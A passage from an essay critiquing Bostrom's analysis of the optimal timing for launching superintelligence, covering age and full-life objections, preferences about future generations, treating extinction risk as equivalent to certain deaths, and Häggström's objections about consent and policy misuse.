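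The result could reverse if about 70 years counts as a full life, because the old would then gain little from extra years while the young would still have a full life to lose. Bostrom replies that life seems complete by old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

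His argument from priority assumes that the worst off would get the new medicine in time. Superintelligence might spread it quickly. But if it took decades to spread, as Clancy assumes ordinary technology does, most of the old and sick people in poor countries would share the danger of an early launch but die before the benefits reached them.

### Children, consent and policy

Many parents care about their children's future and might refuse a gamble on their behalf. Bostrom answers that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

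This reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Existing people can also care whether their family line, their culture or humanity itself continues. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about possible future generations, but his models leave these preferences out. Including them would still count only people alive today, and even moderate preferences make a large difference to the best delay. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and Bostrom's constant hazard, the best delay rises from eight months to about seven years. If they value it as much as 14,000 more years, the best delay is about 28 years.

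Like Jones, Bostrom treats a risk of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people. Judged by average life expectancy, a launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would therefore be slightly better than no launch. Hardly anyone would accept that. A defender might answer that knowingly killing most people is worse than exposing everyone to a risk, but that means accepting that life expectancy alone can't determine whether to launch.

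In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Some of them may misjudge their own interests, but he rejects the paternalism of imposing the gamble on them anyway.

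The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a heart patient chooses for one person and can refuse, whereas a launch would affect everyone at once, including people who had said no. Age differences make this worse, since an early launch could benefit an 80-year-old at the expense of a 25-year-old. Häggström's proposal has a problem too, because a majority that votes to wait also decides for people who will die before the launch. But those people would die of causes that already threaten them, and most people think failing to rescue someone is morally different from endangering them. The paper does not answer the objection.

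Häggström also criticizes the decision to study only existing people. He calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless policies as mere results of a calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he dreads what policymakers might do with the paper.

Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and the paper's subtitle limits it to "Existing People". Philosophers often work out what follows from a moral view without endorsing it. But Häggström is right that readers can easily lose sight of these limits, because Bostrom also declares without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison and ends with practical advice to move quickly towards AGI. Someone who gives the person-affecting view only partial weight could accept every calculation behind that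 advice and still reject it. Bostrom had originally planned to analyze the best timing on the impersonal view as well, but the note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that he left this for future work, which "might never get done".
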